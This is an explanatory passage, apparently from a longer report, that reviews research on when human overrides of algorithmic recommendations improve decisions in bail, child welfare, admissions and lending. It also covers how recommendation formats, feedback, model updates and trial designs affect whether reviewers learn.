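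Angelova, Dobbie and Yang separated the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm from the rest. The stronger group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, though that estimate is imprecise.

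The researchers conclude that the groups differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report included some of this information, such as whether the defendant had a telephone, lived out of state or seemed to pose a threat to someone. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release people without a telephone or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed a threat or another aggravating factor, although these did predict misconduct.

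The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone who had been out on release and now faced a charge of homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

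In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, and less on demographics such as race. The sample is small and judges may not describe their own reasons accurately, but the answers fit the court records.

Since much of the useful information was already in writing, the court could add it to the algorithm's inputs. Similarly, if a bank finds that its best officers rely on letters promising steady work, it could add those letters to its own algorithm's inputs. The officers would then have less of an advantage over the algorithm, and there would be less need for overrides.

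### A fault in a child-welfare tool

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied overrides of a machine that was sometimes plainly wrong. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, a tool began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would need to leave home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

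The county later discovered that the tool had misread some of its data, often recording a zero where the files contained a different value. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

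The workers could do this because they heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start with the tool would check the records as carefully.

The study is good evidence that reviewers can limit the damage from faulty inputs, although the workers still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake. It doesn't show that reviewers would improve on a tool that works properly, because the workers relied largely on information that the tool should have had. It also doesn't compare the workers' decisions with following every score, which would require knowing what happened to the children in cases that nobody investigated.

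A bank can run a similar check on past data. If it discovers that the software misread some files, it can see whether officers overrode the software's suggestions on those files more often than on others. If they didn't, they are probably not catching errors.

### Admissions officers who hardly reacted to the score

In the admissions experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers saw. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so there may have been no effect.

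The result does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants, because the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 1 percentage point and only about 4 percent of these applicants got in. The score also changed by an average of only about two steps on the ten-step scale. Lee and colleagues note that officers may have given the score little weight, or taken it seriously but ignored small differences.

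Even so, the experiment shows that officers can often agree with a model without being much influenced by its score. Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, but randomly showing officers the higher of an applicant's scores made little difference to whether that applicant was admitted. The officers and the models probably agreed mostly because they used much of the same information from the application.

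The experiment can't show whether the officers were right to depart from the scores, because the university had no agreed measure of a good admission. In the results, an officer with excellent judgement would look the same as one who ignored the screen out of habit. Every applicant also had a score, so nobody can compare the results with decisions made without one.

Such a result would still be useful to a bank. If officers decide the same way whichever model is running, the bank can't tell which model is better from their decisions or the resulting profits. It would have to change how officers use the suggestions before it could learn anything from switching models.

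### Loan officers

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with the profit they calculated the AI's recommended terms would have earned.

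On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5 percent of the money lent, but the results varied widely, and 52 percent of the changes raised profit. Officers did better when their written comments contained information that is hard to put into a model, such as details about suppliers, family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have had weekly targets to meet. Results were also worse for complicated applications and applicants from unfamiliar industries.

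These are correlations, and the comparison covers only approved loans, so it omits cases where an officer refused a bad applicant whom the AI would have accepted. For loans that the AI would have refused, the main calculation uses the terms the AI would have recommended instead of treating the loan as refused. The average therefore reflects officers' changes to loan terms more than their decisions to approve or refuse.

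The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans that officers approved. The company had brought officers back because the AI was refusing too many people after regulators capped interest rates, so many of these overrides may reflect a wish to lend more rather than strong disagreement about individual applicants. Comparing the officers' decisions with the AI's at the same approval rate, as in the bail study, would separate the two explanations.

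In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly by their default rates as well as by how many loans they approved. After that, hard-to-record information helped profits more, and the harm from personal ties and targets mostly shrank, while complexity and tiredness did more harm. The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so other changes at the time may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that the quality of overrides depends partly on what officers are rewarded for.

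*Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, a US online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification by a person. Reviewed borrowers ended up with higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. The paper attributes this mainly to reviewers interpreting the same information differently. But a reviewer can rank borrowers well and still raise rates too much on average, so better prediction doesn't prove that the reviews were profitable. The reviewers also changed interest rates, whereas the officers in the bank example approve or refuse.

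In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists (officers, underwriters and processors) to judge simplified versions of real loan applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI model had already extracted everything useful from the applications, so a specialist who departed from it could improve a decision only by luck. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that specialists who saw the AI's estimate as a percentage were about 10 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with ideal use of the AI. Accuracy is a fair measure here because the bonus treated both kinds of mistake alike.

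### When reviewers had something to add

| Setting | What reviewers had beyond the machine | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | facts in a written report | a few judges used them well, most did not |
| Child welfare | the call and the correct records | workers partly corrected wrong scores |
| Admissions | recommendation letters | officers hardly reacted to the score, and their choices had no agreed measure of success |
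| Small-business loans | a 30-minute meeting | better results when officers recorded such information, but no gain on average |
| LendingClub | a second reading of the borrower's information | adjustments predicted defaults |
| Experiment with loan specialists | nothing useful | departures from the AI lowered accuracy |

The usual argument for keeping the override is that reviewers have private information. These studies suggest that such information is necessary for overrides to improve decisions, but not sufficient. The bail judges and the Chinese loan officers both had it, and on average neither group improved on the machine. The child-welfare workers did well, but they had a much easier task. They could check a score against records that contradicted it and notice, for example, that the software had overlooked a past case, whereas a loan officer might have to predict whether a borrower's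 brother would help with repayments.

The bail study's 90 percent figure may not apply to banks. Bail hearings in that city usually last less than five minutes, and the judge has normally decided beforehand, while a loan officer may spend half an hour with the applicant and so has more chance to learn something new. But the bail algorithm is a simple points system, and a lender's model with thousands of variables leaves fewer useful facts for the officer to discover. It isn't clear which difference matters more. Even for judges, whom researchers have studied most, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

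The bail study also found large differences in skill between judges. If loan officers differ as much, allowing or forbidding overrides for everyone will be the wrong choice for some of them. With enough cases per officer, a bank could give more freedom to those who do well. But the bail study had about 600 cases per judge and still described most individual estimates as too noisy to rely on.

### Yes or no, or a score?

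The theory so far has mostly assumed a yes-or-no suggestion, which keeps the learning problem small but withholds information from the reviewer. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that withholding information improved decisions. Specialists who saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50 percent were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score.

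Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55 percent chance of repaying. Under the experiment's bonus, the specialist should approve. But a specialist who distrusts the AI, or dislikes something in the application, may see 55 percent as a weak recommendation and refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50 percent", this applicant looks the same as one with a score of 90 percent, so the specialist is more likely to approve both and avoid that mistake.

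Yes-or-no messages with cutoffs of 30 or 70 percent did worse than the one with a cutoff of 50 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff for a yes-or-no message is roughly the point where someone relying only on the AI would start approving loans. With the loan payoffs used here, that point is a 70 percent chance of repayment.

A yes-or-no message can also push people towards a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the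 same effect as a penalty for departing from a default. A loan officer who would approve the electrician after seeing "65 percent" might therefore refuse her after seeing "refuse", even with the same letter on the desk.

That push helps if the officer has nothing to add, as in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, but does harm if the officer knows better. The missing detail also matters more when officers have private information. Suppose the software refuses 100 applicants who have good letters. Half of them have middling files, and 90 percent of these would repay. The other half have poor files, and only 50 percent of these would repay. An officer who sees only "refuse" and doesn't study the files can't tell the two halves apart. Approving all 100 earns nothing overall, because 70 percent would repay, which is the break-even rate. An officer who sees the score can approve just the 50 with middling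 files and earn 50 × (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 10.

Another field experiment suggests that seeing the reasons for an algorithm's recommendations can help loan officers choose which ones to override. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu describes an experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation. They didn't override much more often, but they chose their overrides better because they could see when the factors didn't fit together. The human-AI teams wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. Still, decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too much.

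Showing reviewers more detail can also discourage them from checking records. The hotline workers saw a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have led workers to trust the display and stop opening the original records.

A bank whose officers have useful private information could try three messages: "approve", "refuse" and "refuse, but close". In the example with the letters, the third message recovers the whole gain of 10 because it separates middling files from poor ones. It also makes learning only a little harder. With 100 machine policies, 10,000 applications and a reviewer who doesn't change, the software's regret bound is 429 with two messages, about 526 with three and 960 with a ten-step score. The bank can test the third message by randomly assigning applicants to officers who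 see either two or three messages and comparing the average profit.

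## Whether reviewers learn when to override

The guarantee for a bank that freezes its software and lets an officer learn assumes that the officer remembers every outcome and draws the right conclusion from it. Real officers learn from what they happen to notice, and few researchers have followed reviewers long enough to find out how well this works. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change how they decide as they get used to the advice.

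Comparisons between experienced and inexperienced reviewers give mixed results. The Chinese loan officers who had approved more loans than their colleagues made better changes to the AI's terms, but experience made no clear difference among the bail judges. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence of learning, because officers with poor results may leave the job. Data from several years of use are more informative.

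### Virginia judges and the risk score

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a points-based risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent record. The score recommended diversion for roughly the quarter of defendants least likely to be convicted of another felony within three years. Diversion meant probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

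*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the influence of a risk tool's recommendation by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows that judges were responding to the recommendation. In the first two years, defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The jump was already smaller in the two-year window starting a year later, and in most later windows it was indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

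Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have attracted attention at first because it was new and courts were training people to use it, or that judges tried it and didn't find it useful. The second would be a kind of learning, but judges can't have learned much from complete results, because the score predicts convictions over three years and its influence was already falling before the first defendants had completed that period.

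Using a tool less is also different from learning when to override it. A judge who had learned when to override the score would keep following it where it helped. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk estimate from court records and found no sign that judges departed from the official score in cases where the two disagreed. Judges were more likely to divert defendants who were young, female or unemployed. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so some of these overrides probably served a goal other than preventing crime. In the bandit model both sides want the same payoff, so the Virginia courts are only a partial test of it.

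### An hour with a better or a worse machine

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied how the quality of a machine affects the people who use it. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose the candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could check against real test results. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received suggestions from a machine that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent or almost always, and they knew which they had. After each of the first 12 applications, they found out whether they had been right. The main results are based on the remaining 32, for which they got no such feedback.

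| Help | Machine alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker machine | 75% | about 75% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger machine | 85% | about 74% | 19 seconds |

The difference of one percentage point between the last two groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker machine did better on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with a very good machine stop paying attention. The time they spent fits this explanation, but their accuracy fits it less well. Recruiters with the stronger machine would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. They followed it in only about 74 percent of cases, and their overrides lowered their accuracy by around ten percentage points.

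Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the weaker machine learned to work with it and improved, but his comparison of the first and second halves of the 32 applications gives little support for that. The weaker machine raised accuracy by 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 points in the second. The recruiters did get faster. The extra time they spent on each application fell from 12 seconds to 8, without any loss of accuracy. They may have learned more during the first 12 applications, when they still received feedback. An hour's work is weak evidence of what happens over months, and a bank shouldn't install a worse model based on this experiment.

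### Late, scattered and outdated lessons

Learning is harder for loan officers than it was for these recruiters in their first 12 applications. An officer who approves a three-year loan waits three years for the full result and, at 500 applications a year, makes 1,500 more decisions in the meantime.

Officers also tend to learn of defaults before repayments. Suppose an officer overrides 100 refusals, and 90 of these borrowers will repay. Ten will default, five of them in the first year. At the end of that year the officer knows of five defaults and no completed repayments, and may decide to stop overriding, although 90 percent repayment is far above the 70 percent needed to break even. The bank can prevent this mistake by giving officers a benchmark. If half of all defaults happen in the first year, 100 loans that only just broke even would have had 15 defaults by then, so five is a very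 good result. A benchmark can't help when an officer overrides an approval, because nobody finds out whether the refused applicant would have repaid.

Each officer also sees few cases of any one kind. In the earlier example, 80 out of 1,000 applicants were self-employed people with a good letter. If 20 officers share the work equally, each sees four. By the usual rule of thumb, it takes about 25 outcomes to tell a repayment rate of 90 percent from the break-even rate of 70 percent, so the bank would have to process more than 6,000 applications before each officer had seen enough. If the officers pooled their results, they would have 25 outcomes after about 310 applications. A bank can therefore help its officers learn much faster by keeping a shared record of overrides, with the reason for each and how the loan turned out.

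The software may have changed by the time the results come in. An update can invalidate what a reviewer has learned about the machine, such as "it is too strict with electricians" or "a score of 7 is usually safe". Lessons about applicants, such as "people with a letter promising steady work usually repay", remain true after an update. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues built put most applicants in different score bands, so an officer who had learned what a 7 meant under one model would have had to relearn it under the other, as the players in the online game described earlier did when their program changed.

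If a bank retrains its model every year and its loans run for three years, the final results for one model arrive after two or three others have replaced it. Even an officer who calculated perfectly and received every result at once would do worse because of these changes. With 100 override policies and one fixed model, the regret bound for 10,000 applications is 429. If the bank replaces the model after every 1,000 applications and the officer has to start learning again each time, the ten bounds add up to 1,357, or 0.136 per application. A bank should therefore update its model only when it expects the improvement to outweigh the losses while officers relearn, and should tell them which kinds of applicant the new model treats differently.

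### Averaging two opinions

Even with plenty of feedback, officers may learn the wrong thing, because many people average a machine's estimate with their own and give the machine's the same weight in every case, whether or not they have information the machine lacks. More practice can't fix this habit, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

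Suppose the software shows its estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, and its estimates are correct for what is in the file. The software estimates 60 percent from the electrician's file, and her letter adds 20 points. The officer reads the file a little too harshly and estimates 55 percent, which the letter raises to 75. For a shopkeeper, the software estimates 65 percent. The officer knows nothing beyond the shopkeeper's file, but reads it too generously and estimates 79 percent.

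| | Machine's estimate | Officer's own estimate | Average of the two | Machine's estimate plus what only the officer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician, good letter | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Shopkeeper, nothing new | 65% | 79% | 72% | 65% |

Approving is worthwhile above 70 percent, so an officer who averages the two estimates wrongly refuses the electrician and wrongly approves the shopkeeper. No fixed level of trust in the machine gets both cases right, because the officer must give their own estimate more than two thirds of the weight to approve the electrician, but less than about 36 percent to refuse the shopkeeper. An officer who adjusts their general trust in the machine after each bad result will move back and forth between the two mistakes.

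Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in online experiments where people predicted the demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, which raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information of their own, and not closely enough when they had none. Showing them which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25 percent, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In another experiment, telling participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information it didn't have reduced errors by 34 percent. Participants were forecasting a number, whereas a lender makes a yes-or-no decision, so the gain for a lender could be larger or smaller.

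A bank could apply this remedy by showing officers the facts that the model has already taken into account and asking, "What do you know that isn't on this list, and how much does it change the chance of repayment?" *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking for an adjustment like this and feeding it into the algorithm. In simplified models, this gives more accurate predictions than asking people for a complete forecast, because a complete forecast also contains their random errors about everything else. The method works best if officers can see a score. An officer who sees only "refuse" has no number to adjust, although "refuse, but close" would give some idea of how much new information it takes to justify an approval.

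The list of facts also helps prevent double counting. Suppose an applicant's debts lower the model's estimate from 85 to 75 percent. An officer who notices the debts and takes off another 10 points ends up at 65 and refuses a good applicant. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this error, called correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, which models when AI advice improves or worsens people's decisions.

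Professionals make this mistake too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. They concluded that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

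Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people fail to respond to AI advice mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they distrust the AI. If the same is true of loan officers, showing them how their past overrides turned out should help more than telling them how accurate the model is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also found that automating the cases in which the AI was confident captured nearly all the benefit, and that showing people the AI's prediction in the remaining cases added almost nothing. A lender that has to keep the override can't fully adopt this approach.

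### Choosing which facts the reviewer considers

Besides helping officers learn from the cases that come up, the designer can influence what they learn by choosing which facts the software shows them. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, using the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects.

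In their model, the true risk is a constant plus a weighted sum of the test results. The true weight of test i is aᵢ, and the doctor believes that it is hᵢ. The results are independent of one another, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The doctor applies their own weights to the selected tests and leaves out the rest. If the doctor has the constant right, the expected squared error is

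(sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown) + (sum of aᵢ² over the tests hidden).

Showing a test therefore helps at once only if the doctor's mistake about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. In the example that Noti and colleagues give, there are three tests:

| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
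| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so strongly that hiding it is better for a single decision. Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925, while showing all three gives 0.2525.

Suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the doctor makes a large error on the first patient and none afterwards. If it keeps showing only tests 2 and 3, the doctor corrects the small mistake about test 3 but never learns to use test 1, so every later decision has an error of 0.09.

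| Decision | Error with all three tests | Total so far | Error with tests 2 and 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |

Teaching the doctor to use test 1 is worthwhile from the third decision. Slower learning delays this to the fourth decision if each use halves the doctor's mistake about test 1, and to the fourteenth if each use removes only a tenth of the mistake. If the doctor never learns, the loss from showing test 1 is 0.25 every time instead of 0.09, and the algorithm should always hide it.

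The answer also depends on how much the institution cares about later decisions. Noti and colleagues give each decision's error δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. When δ is close to 1, later decisions count almost as much as the first. With the fast learner, teaching is better if δ is above 0.64. They prove that showing the same set of tests every time is always among the best strategies, so the algorithm never needs a gradual curriculum. As δ rises or the doctor learns more efficiently, the best set becomes more informative.

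These results are much more encouraging than those for two learners, because the model leaves out most of what makes that problem hard. In the main analysis, the algorithm has access to the doctor's beliefs about every test and rate of learning, so it can predict the effect of any selection. Under opacity, it would not have this information. The algorithm also starts with the true weights, so it has nothing to learn, and the doctor has no private information. Finally, the doctor's beliefs about a test are certain to approach the truth if the test is used enough, whereas a loan officer may get the results years later or never.

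Mistakes about the doctor's beliefs can greatly increase the error in the doctor's decisions. Suppose the algorithm estimates that the doctor gives test 1 a weight of 0.5 when the actual weight is 0.8. For a single decision, it calculates an error of only 0.04 from showing the test, less than the 0.09 from hiding it. It therefore shows all three tests, and the error is 0.2525, when hiding test 1 would have made it 0.0925. Noti and colleagues find that the best selection tolerates larger mistakes of this kind when the tests differ more in value. They also ask whether an algorithm that adapts its selection to a person's understanding is simplifying the problem or manipulating the person. They consider it reasonable to introduce a doctor to a new blood test, but undesirable to lead the doctor to order costly or invasive tests that reveal less than other available ones.

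A bank could train its officers on closed cases. If officers tend to overreact to irregular income, they could practise on old loans that show it prominently and see immediately, rather than years later, whether each borrower repaid. No applicant would then lose a loan because of the officers' first large errors. However, old files have the gaps described earlier, so they can't fully replace live applicants.

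### Measuring whether reviewers improve

To find out whether any of this works, a bank needs a trial that separates the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of having seen them for months. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for this purpose. Suppose a bank measures the average profit per applicant in the sixth month of a trial and gets these invented results:

| Officers in month six | Profit per applicant |
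|---|---|
| Have never seen suggestions | 0.060 |
| See suggestions for the first time | 0.090 |
| Have seen suggestions since month one | 0.080 |
| Saw suggestions for five months and now work without them | 0.050 |

- The **immediate effect** compares officers who are seeing suggestions for the first time with those who have never seen any: 0.090 − 0.060 = 0.030.
- The **habituation effect** compares long-term users with first-time users: 0.080 − 0.090 = −0.010.
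- The **global effect** compares long-term users with officers who have never seen suggestions: 0.080 − 0.060 = 0.020. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The **skilling effect** compares officers who have just lost the suggestions with those who never had them: 0.050 − 0.060 = −0.010.

An ordinary trial, which gives suggestions to half the officers throughout, would show only the gain of 0.020. The bank would not notice that officers were using the software less well than at the start, or that they had become worse at working without it.

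A trial that randomizes whether the officer sees a suggestion for each applicant can give a wrong estimate of even the global effect, because officers carry habits formed with suggestions into the cases without them. In the extreme case, where seeing half the suggestions changes officers as much as seeing all of them, the trial would compare 0.080 with 0.050 and overstate the gain by half. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design is biased if people come to rely on the machine too much, gradually start to ignore it, or slowly learn when to trust it.

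They recommend a "stepped double wedge" design instead. The bank assigns officers at random to a schedule, and the software keeps recording its suggestions even when officers can't see them. A three-month version would look like this:

| Group of officers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | on | on | on |
| Never | off | off | off |
| Start in month 2 | off | on | on |
| Start in month 3 | off | off | on |
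| Stop in month 2 | on | off | off |
| Stop in month 3 | on | on | off |

In month 3, comparing the group that has just started with the "never" group gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the "always" group gives the habituation effect. The group that has just stopped is used to measure the skilling effect.

This design needs a larger trial. Detecting the difference of 0.04 per applicant discussed earlier, between free overriding and following every suggestion, took about 900 applicants per group. If profits varied by a similar amount, detecting a habituation effect of 0.01 would take 16 times as many, or about 14,400 per group, and differences between individual officers would increase that number. Wang and Baiocchi show how to divide a fixed number of decision-makers among the schedules so that the estimates are as precise as possible in the worst case. A small lender would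 still have to combine results from many months or be able to detect only large changes.

The design also assumes that the software doesn't change during the trial and that officers don't influence one another. If a bank wants its officers to share results, it should therefore assign each branch a single schedule and allow sharing only within branches.

The habituation effect covers all of an officer's decisions, so it can be positive even if the officer's overrides get worse. An officer who overrides badly will earn more by copying a good model more often. To see whether officers are learning when to override, the bank should also track the monthly profit from overridden refusals and check whether it grows faster among officers who get feedback on their past overrides than among those who don't.
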